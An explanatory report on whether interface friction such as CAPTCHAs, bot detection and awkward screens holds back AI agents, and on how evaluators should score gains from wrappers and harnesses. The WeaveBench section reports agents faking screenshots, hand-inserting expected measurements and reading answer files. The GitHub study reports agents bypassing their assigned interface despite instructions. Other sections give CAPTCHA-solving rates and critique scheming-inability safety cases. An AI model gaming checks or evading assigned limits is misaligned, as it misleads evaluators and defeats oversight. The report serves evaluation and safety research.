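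Interface friction can serve as a safeguard only if someone is watching. At five seconds per step, a person would need over 26 minutes to review the 318 steps that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged on an *OSWorld 2.0* task. Some harnesses also send many actions in one batch or operate windows in the background, where a person wouldn't see them. The information a reviewer needs may not even be on the screen.

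In *Terminal Is All You Need*, De Masi (2026) argues that text terminals are easier to supervise than graphical interfaces. People can see an agent's clicks but can't easily inspect or reproduce them afterwards, while a terminal leaves a written record of each command and its result. De Masi also notes that a raw API can be hard for people to understand, and that clear visuals don't help a supervisor who doesn't understand the application.

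The argument is theoretical. De Masi proposes a study in which people supervise the same task through either a text record or a screen replay, but has not run it. A text record would probably suit a programmer better than a payroll clerk. The owner can also add missing safeguards to either interface, by recording every click with the agent's stated reason, or by showing each API payment in plain language and waiting for approval.

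### Barriers built on purpose

A confusing menu unintentionally slows an agent. The vendor chose it for other reasons and may simplify it in the next update because customers complained, without considering attackers. Owners build other barriers to stop unwanted use, and can test them and repair them when they fail. Some of these barriers still depend on agents' limitations.

| Barrier | What it does | Do more capable agents weaken it? |
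|---|---|---|
| Human-verification test | Gives visitors a puzzle that should be easy for people | Yes, because it works only while agents fail |
| Bot detection | Looks for signs of automation in traffic or behaviour | Probably, if agents come to behave more like people |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions an account can take | Not directly, but attackers may obtain more accounts |
| Permissions | Block actions that an account has no right to take | Only if agents find a flaw or obtain other credentials |
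| Human approval | Holds an action until a person accepts it | Not directly, but the person has to check carefully |

A rate limit or a permission applies equally to clumsy and skilled agents. A wrapper doesn't remove it as long as the owner enforces it on the server rather than in the user interface.

### Do human-verification tests still stop agents?

To keep out automated visitors, websites use *CAPTCHAs*, puzzles such as typing distorted letters or dragging a piece into place. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) found that the best agents scored about 53 points below people on interactive puzzles.

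A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, varying the difficulty and the amount of distracting material on the page. In another condition, the agent also had to reach the answer through a plausible series of actions, such as a continuous drag. These are the success rates of the three best models.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
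|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting page | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Answer and actions both checked | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The rows in the table don't all cover the same puzzles. Only five kinds of puzzle had harder versions, and only eight had the check on actions. Opus 4.6 averaged about 98% on the plain versions of those first five kinds, so its drop to 62% is larger than it appears in the table. Its score on the other set of eight kinds fell from 88.0% to 23.8% with the check.

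Distorted text, the classic CAPTCHA, no longer stops leading models. Four of the eight models tested transcribed it correctly every time. Checking the agent's actions as well as its answer was much more effective in this test. When the task was to restore a scrambled picture, Opus 4.6 succeeded 96.5% of the time if only its answer counted, but never if its actions also had to match what the checker expected.

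These results probably overstate the protection that the same tests offer today, because newer models have replaced all three. But Song and colleagues simulated the puzzles and left out much of the bot detection that real websites use, and that detection may stop agents that pass the puzzle. The main results also cover only models. A website would need to test people on the same puzzles, because a check that rejects most agents is of little use if it also rejects many customers.

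An agent that can keep trying can pass a verification test even with a low success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, a 45% chance of passing would rise to 83% over three attempts. Verification tests therefore work better with a limit on attempts.

*MCA-Bench* (2025) proposes tests that adapt their difficulty to the visitor, examine the timing and continuity of movements, and give each session its own context so that nobody can reuse a solution. Such tests may stay effective longer than a fixed puzzle, but they still rely on a difference between people and agents that developers are trying to reduce. Website operators who are mainly worried about spam or bulk purchases could limit those directly, whether they come from people or agents.

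### Amazon's attempts to keep shopping agents out

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows how hard it can be to maintain a deliberate barrier against agents that customers want to use. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop, but neither kept Comet out.

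Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. An appeals court paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, and cancelled it on 4 August.

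The decision depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The judges found that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and the assistant is only a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under federal or Californian computer-crime law (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). A court might rule differently on an agent that connects to a shop directly from its developer's servers.

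The court said it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open claims under other laws. Amazon can still set conditions for using its site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the judges. A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

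Constantin also lists Amazon's complaints about Muse, including that it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

Amazon can write to, block and sue Perplexity and Meta because they are identifiable companies. Anonymous criminals are harder to reach in any of these ways, so a retailer can't count on the same legal pressure against fraud. Amazon could also respond to each new agent because it was monitoring its site and had staff to act, but nobody monitors a confusing menu for agents that get past it or acts when they do.

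### Attacks through a web page

If friction protected against cyberattacks, agents should do badly when they have to find security flaws through a browser, and in October 2025 they did. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 36 web applications with deliberate flaws. The agents worked on a desktop with standard security tools and had 30 steps to find a hidden piece of text. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four of the 36 (11.1%), and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved none.

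Ren and colleagues concluded that controlling the computer wasn't the agents' main problem. The agents did about equally well with screenshots alone, screenshots with a text list of controls, or screenshots with numbered labels. They planned poorly and used the security tools badly. The best model solved two more challenges when it was allowed more steps.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because each model had at most four successes in each condition, so only a very large difference would have been visible. The agent also operated a graphical desktop in all three conditions, so the experiment compared ways of seeing a screen and did not test a programmatic interface. In *Programming with Pixels*, Claude Sonnet 4 solved most of a different set of security puzzles only when it had access to files and a shell. Working through a screen may therefore have kept the models in *HackWorld*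 from solving some puzzles they could otherwise have solved, although its puzzles may also have been harder.

Newer security results, such as Claude Mythos Preview's on the Cooling Tower range, are much stronger, but they don't separately measure what agents can do through web pages. *HackWorld* therefore shows only what older models could do with one interface, and website owners can't conclude from it that a browser will hold back current agents.

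### Can a safety case rest on an agent's trouble with an interface?

Developers sometimes justify releasing a model with a *safety case*, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes one based on inability, meaning the model can't do something harmful even without safeguards. The developer identifies ways an attacker could use the model, chooses test tasks that represent the skills required, and shows the model fails them.

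Suppose a developer tests a model on a simulated pump-control panel, and it fails all 50 attempts. The test shows only that the model can't use the panel. The model might still help someone interfere with a real pumping station, because an attacker might have a wrapper that gives it an easier interface.

To establish inability, *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that a model still fail after training on the test tasks and keep failing as people modify the system during its use. Interface friction can't easily meet that standard. In the OpenGCUA tests, a new harness alone roughly tripled DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's full pass rate.

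Fifty failures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they are compatible with a true success rate of almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

Problems like these can affect published safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument covered just the language model or also its tools, memory and surrounding software. They asked how long the argument would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. They also pointed out that the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer was working to improve. Developers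 are also working to improve computer use, which they sell as a product.

A narrower claim could still be useful. A developer might argue that a particular model and harness can't yet operate a particular console, that no other route to the equipment is open, and that the claim expires in three months. To rely on it, the developer would have to repeat the tests or withdraw the claim after any of these changes:

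- The model, its tools or its harness changes.
- Someone publishes a wrapper, a manual or an API for the equipment.
- Lower prices let an attacker afford many more attempts.
- Logs show agents getting further through the console than they did in tests.

The tests should measure partial progress as well as complete success. An agent might fail every full attempt for months while learning to finish eight of the nine stages, and one more improvement could then make it dangerous. The developer would need to set the warning level well below that point.

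Monitoring also has to continue after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety evaluation of critical systems doesn't stop when people start using them. Some developers make limited provision for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, but the paper asks for more detail about what would require an update. A fixed testing schedule could easily be too slow for interface friction, because anyone can release a wrapper between two tests.

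Goemans and colleagues also require a plan for revising the safety case and evidence that the developer can respond effectively to new risks. A company that offers a model through its own service can restrict access when a wrapper appears. But it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so a safety case for an open model would have to account for future wrappers before release.

An equipment owner can instead make what Goemans and colleagues call a *control* argument, that existing safeguards prevent the system from causing the harm. The owner could let an agent use only the operator's panel, block its access to files and other network routes, and require a person to approve dangerous commands. To test those safeguards, the owner could give an agent a working wrapper and check that it still can't open a valve without approval.

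## How should evaluators treat gains from wrappers and from better computer use?

Suppose an agent completes 40% of a set of tasks through the screen and 65% after somebody writes it a wrapper. Evaluators disagree about whether to credit the extra 25 percentage points to the model. An owner who gives a test agent a working wrapper wants to know the worst that could happen, so the higher score is useful. Someone comparing two models might reject the same score as unfair.

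### Two positions

One position is that a wrapper changes the test. Its builders worked out the file format and chose the commands, which may have been the hardest part of the task, so the higher score partly measures their work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning benchmarks, took this position with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The Decoder reports that the foundation kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for one task. In tests with Duke University that supported the decision, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% in a known environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

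The other position is that risk depends on what a model and its tools can do together. A criminal benefits from a wrapper no matter who wrote it, so a test that leaves out a cheap wrapper understates the danger. This reasoning underlies *elicitation*, in which evaluators try to get the best performance a model can give. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities and lists access to external tools as one way to raise performance after training.

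The positions conflict only if one score has to answer every question.

| Question | Suitable test | When to include a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | The same interface, harness and budget for every model | If every model gets it |
| How well will an agent do this job for us? | The setup that the organisation will use | If the organisation will have it |
| How much harm could someone do with this model? | The best setup that a plausible attacker could assemble | If the attacker could find, buy or build it |

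The result of even a fair comparison between models depends on the interface. In the business-platform tests described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked last of four models in the browser and second with free code.

### Dividing a 35-point gain

An invented example shows what an evaluator can learn by testing two models through both interfaces.

| | Screen | Wrapper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
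| New model | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Change | +35 points | +15 points | −20 points |

The screen score equals the wrapper score minus the gap. The gain through the screen therefore equals the gain with the wrapper plus the fall in the gap:

35 = 15 + 20

The new model seems to be better at the work itself, since 15 points of the gain appear even when the agent doesn't have to use the screen. The other 20 points come from a smaller interface gap.

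A company whose agents work through the screen would gain 35 points by switching to the new model, while a company that already has the wrapper would gain 15. For an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, the most important number is the old model's 65% with the wrapper. If the evaluator had set the danger threshold at 60% and tested only through the screen, the old model would have scored 40% and been judged safe, even though anyone with the wrapper could already exceed the threshold.

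The value of the wrapper also depends on the model. The wrapper raises the old model's score from 40% to 65%, but the new model's only from 75% to 80%. Neither gain is the wrapper's true share of the combined 40-point improvement, so evaluators should publish all four scores.

Like any matched comparison, this calculation assumes that only the model and the interface differ between the four conditions. Both models have to use the same wrapper, the wrapper has to offer every function the tasks need, and the agents have to use the interface they were assigned. The calculation also assumes no ceiling effect. If a fifth of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 80%, and the new model's wrapper score would already be at that limit. Its real improvement at the work could be larger than 15 points, in which case the calculation would attribute too much of the gain to the interface.

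A subtler version of this problem arises even when every task works, because percentage points can be harder to gain near the top of the scale. The new model's odds of success through the screen are 4.5 times the old model's (3 to 1 instead of 2 to 3). With the wrapper, they are about 2.2 times as high (4 to 1 instead of 13 to 7). The gain with the wrapper is about 51% of the gain through the screen when measured in log odds, compared with 43% in percentage points.

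Chance also affects the size of the measured fall. With 100 tasks in each condition and independent results, the 95% interval for the 20-point fall runs from about 2 to 38 points. With 400 tasks, it runs from about 11 to 29. Using the same tasks in every condition usually narrows the interval further.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, the launch of GPT-6 Astra turned this disagreement into a public dispute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In ARC-AGI-3's games, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

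The agent receives each frame of the game as text, so neither harness tests computer use. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise a conversation when it grows too long, a process called *compaction*.

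Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these features. It explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings, so a test without them doesn't represent what customers get.

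ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

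The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort, so the harness's effect varies with effort level. The better harness was also cheaper at every level. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

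OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9% score and discloses the harness in a footnote, where it also states that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But its results table compares that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. The 92-point gap therefore reflects both a new model and a new harness. Without OpenAI's harness, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to that harness adds the other 37.

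The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's contribution. With both settings on, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize considers those games harder than the ones used to score Astra, but it expects scores on the two sets to differ by no more than 15 points. Most of the 60-point difference between Sol and Astra must therefore come from the model. The harness also contained no strategies for the games, unlike the hand-made one in the Duke tests.

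ARC Prize now plans to publish both results. The Standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for estimating danger, because any paying customer can turn those features on.

Astra also played in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. It wrote programs to read the board, search for routes and plan moves. In a maze game with moving guards, it built one solver for navigation, another for combat and a third for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

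That separation is reasonable for a comparison with people. But the objection that a wrapper contains human intelligence is much weaker when the model writes the wrapper itself. Evaluators could credit a model with any tool it builds during the test, within its budget and without help, and separately report its results with tools that others supply.

### Did the agent use the interface it was given?

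An evaluator can assign an agent one interface and end up measuring another. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents a routine job on GitHub, a site for hosting code: find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit the change, open a request to merge it and count the files in a folder. Each agent had either GitHub's 44 MCP tools or a shell with GitHub's command-line program. Both interfaces are programmatic, so the study can't measure friction from a screen, but it shows how a comparison of interfaces can go wrong.

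In an early version of the experiment, the researchers attached the MCP tools in 21 runs but did not block other ways of reaching GitHub. Only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively. Another six finished the task through the shell without calling any MCP tools, and four contacted GitHub's web API directly. The categories in the paper add up to 25, so some runs may appear twice. Instructions to use the assigned interface made little difference.

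The researchers then removed the credentials that let agents switch interfaces. In all 25 command-line runs with a record of tool calls, the agents used only the command line. But in the MCP condition, agents used only MCP tools in just 11 of the 17 recorded runs. Without these records, an evaluator might have credited MCP with the low cost of a run in which the agent used the shell.

The main experiment, in August 2026, covered seven harnesses and five models, though not every combination. Token use depended far more on the harness than on the interface. A typical completed run read 14,660 tokens in the harness that used the fewest and 288,808 in the one that used the most, about 20 times as many. Thirteen pairs of runs compared MCP with the command line using the same harness and model. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Repeating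 an identical setup typically changed token use by a factor of 1.5, so the results don't establish which interface uses fewer tokens. The experiment also covered only one job, and most of the commercial models ran once per setup.

A badly written credential nearly distorted the results. It caused GitHub to refuse every MCP call in one run, but the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. With that run included, failed runs accounted for over 40% of the money spent in the MCP condition. After the researchers fixed the credential and repeated the run, the share fell to 12.9%.

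Li and colleagues found more serious rule-breaking in WeaveBench, whose tasks require both a screen and a command line. They had a judge model inspect the full record of each run, including its files, screenshots, logs and actions. It checked for nine shortcuts that agents had taken in trial runs, such as drawing a fake screenshot, inserting the expected measurements by hand, or reading the answer file. A run scored zero if the judge was confident that the agent had taken a shortcut and could quote the evidence.

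GPT-5.5 passed 61 tasks (53.5%) when the judge saw only the finished work and 38 (33.3%) when it saw the whole record. The instructions explicitly told agents not to fake screenshots, and an agent that skipped one could say so in a note and lose only the points for it. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs, which isn't ideal, but one of the researchers spot-checked its verdicts against the records.

The names of an agent's tools don't always show which interface it used. The official screen tools made up 34% of GPT-5.5's calls, but the agent also took screenshots and moved the mouse through shell commands. Counting those raises the share to 63%, so an automatic check that counted only the official tools would have missed almost half of the screen work.

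Evaluators should distinguish faked work from real work done through the wrong interface. A fake screenshot is useless to an employer or an attacker who needs real results, so a run that depends on one should fail every kind of test. An agent that correctly edits a file directly instead of through the application's window has still done the job, so its run should count towards an estimate of what the model can do, but not towards a screen-only score. The distinction affects many results, since coding agents can complete about half of a standard set of screen tasks without any added screen controls.

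### When the grader is wrong

Graders can also reject good work. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the checker marked it as a failure. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

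The errors depended on how each benchmark graded its tasks. WebArena rejected five valid answers among 23 recorded failures, partly because it compared text too strictly. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, had five broken tasks among 23, with causes such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, had no wrong verdicts among 24. These samples are too small to estimate each benchmark's error rate reliably.

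Two models judged the runs, and two groups of people also judged 104 of them. When the researchers removed the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Publishing only text records therefore makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find.

The audit included no passing runs, so it doesn't show that agents are generally better than their scores. WeaveBench's results suggest that wrongly accepted runs can be at least as common as wrongly rejected ones.

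Grading errors can also change the apparent gap between interfaces. Suppose that in the invented example, 10.7% of recorded failures in each of the four conditions are really successes, the same share as in the audit. Correcting these errors shrinks every difference by about a tenth, so the 20-point fall in the gap becomes 18 points. But suppose the errors occur only with the wrapper, because the checker looks for details that the program's window normally fills in, as it did with the FreeCAD sphere described earlier. Correcting them then raises the old model's wrapper score to 68.7% and widens its gap from 25 points to almost 29. Evaluators should audit runs from each interface separately.

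### What elicitation rules require

The European Union has written the second position into its guidance for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as enhancing a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities it can likely attain. The code notes that one model may exist in several versions with different tools. It lists computer use as a capability that can create systemic risk, and access to tools as a further source of risk.

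According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. Such methods include changing the harness, tools, prompts and computing power available during the test.

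Under this standard, a developer would find it hard to justify testing a dangerous capability only through a screen when a misuser could write a wrapper in an afternoon. The test should match what likely misusers can do, so not every imaginable wrapper counts. For some risks, though, misusers could be very capable. The code defines one class of outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could build most of the wrappers described earlier.

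The rules have limited reach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code, and enforcement was due to start in August 2026. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A bank testing an agent on its own console would have to set its own standard. The AI Security Institute's protocol could help, but it is a guide to good practice, not a legal requirement.

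Developers already adjust their tests to what they want to measure. The Future of Life Institute notes reports that cybersecurity tests used flexible token limits and that tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons used results over five attempts. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability without the public version's safeguards, since an estimate of danger shouldn't depend on the model refusing.

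OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic harness to compare how often they cause harm while using a computer. Astra had a rate of 2.4% and Sol 22.0%. Adding Auto-review, an OpenAI safeguard that checks actions, lowered Astra's rate to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%, reducing the difference from 19.6 points to 2.5. The rates without Auto-review are better for comparing the models, and the rates with it are better for predicting what happens when customers have the safeguard on.

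### What evaluators should publish

A single score can't serve all these purposes, but one well-documented experiment can. A useful report would include the following.

| What to publish | Details |
|---|---|
| Both interfaces | Each model's score, time and cost through the screen and the wrapper, on the same tasks |
| Harness | Version, memory settings, and the tool descriptions sent with each request |
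| Wrapper effort | Who built it, the hours and money spent, and whether they saw the tasks or grading code |
| Budget | Limits on time, steps, tokens and attempts, and the reasoning effort |
| Rule compliance | Which interface each run actually used, and how the evaluator scored violations |
| Grading checks | Error rates in a sample of passes and failures from each interface |
| Retesting | The date of the test and the changes that would make it out of date |

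Results are most informative when reported at several levels of wrapper effort. Suppose the old model scores 40% through the screen, 55% with a wrapper that anyone can download, and 65% after an engineer spends 40 hours improving that wrapper. A reader worried about casual misuse could use the 55%, and one worried about organised crime could use the 65%. The builder's access to the grading code matters as much as the hours spent, as it did in the 440-task comparison.

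Giving every agent the same budget isn't always fair. A step limit penalises agents that click, while a spending limit favours whichever interface uses fewer tokens. Evaluators can set generous limits and report when each run finished, so readers can apply their own cut-off. Dong and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost per verified success. If 100 screen attempts cost $100 and 40 succeed, each success costs $2.50. If 100 wrapper attempts cost $50 and 65 succeed, each success costs $0.77.

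Published spending limits should also match what evaluators spend. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, but every published Astra result cost more than $17,000. The policy has a better rule for tools, which are off by default, and ARC Prize declares any that it turns on.

To enforce a screen-only rule, evaluators can block the alternatives, check the action records and publish two scores. Suppose the new model completes 75 of 100 tasks in the screen condition, but opens a terminal and writes a script for eight of those 75. It would score 67% for screen use alone and 75% for completing the work by any honest means. An evaluator who published only the higher score would overstate how far the interface gap had closed.

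The retesting plan should cover the harness and the wrapper as well as the model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew up an example framework based partly on the EU code. Under it, a developer runs a light or full evaluation at set points during development and use, with safety margins. For software agents, each change that would undermine a safety case, such as a new harness or a published wrapper, could trigger a light test through both interfaces. A light test would catch only big changes, because with 30 tasks and a true success rate of 65%, chance alone can move the score by about 17 points in either direction.

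The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how large a safety margin may need to be. If a developer sets a danger level of 80% and the model scores 65% in the developer's best test, the margin seems to be 15 points. But two settings that any customer could turn on raised Astra's score by more than 30 points at the same reasoning effort.
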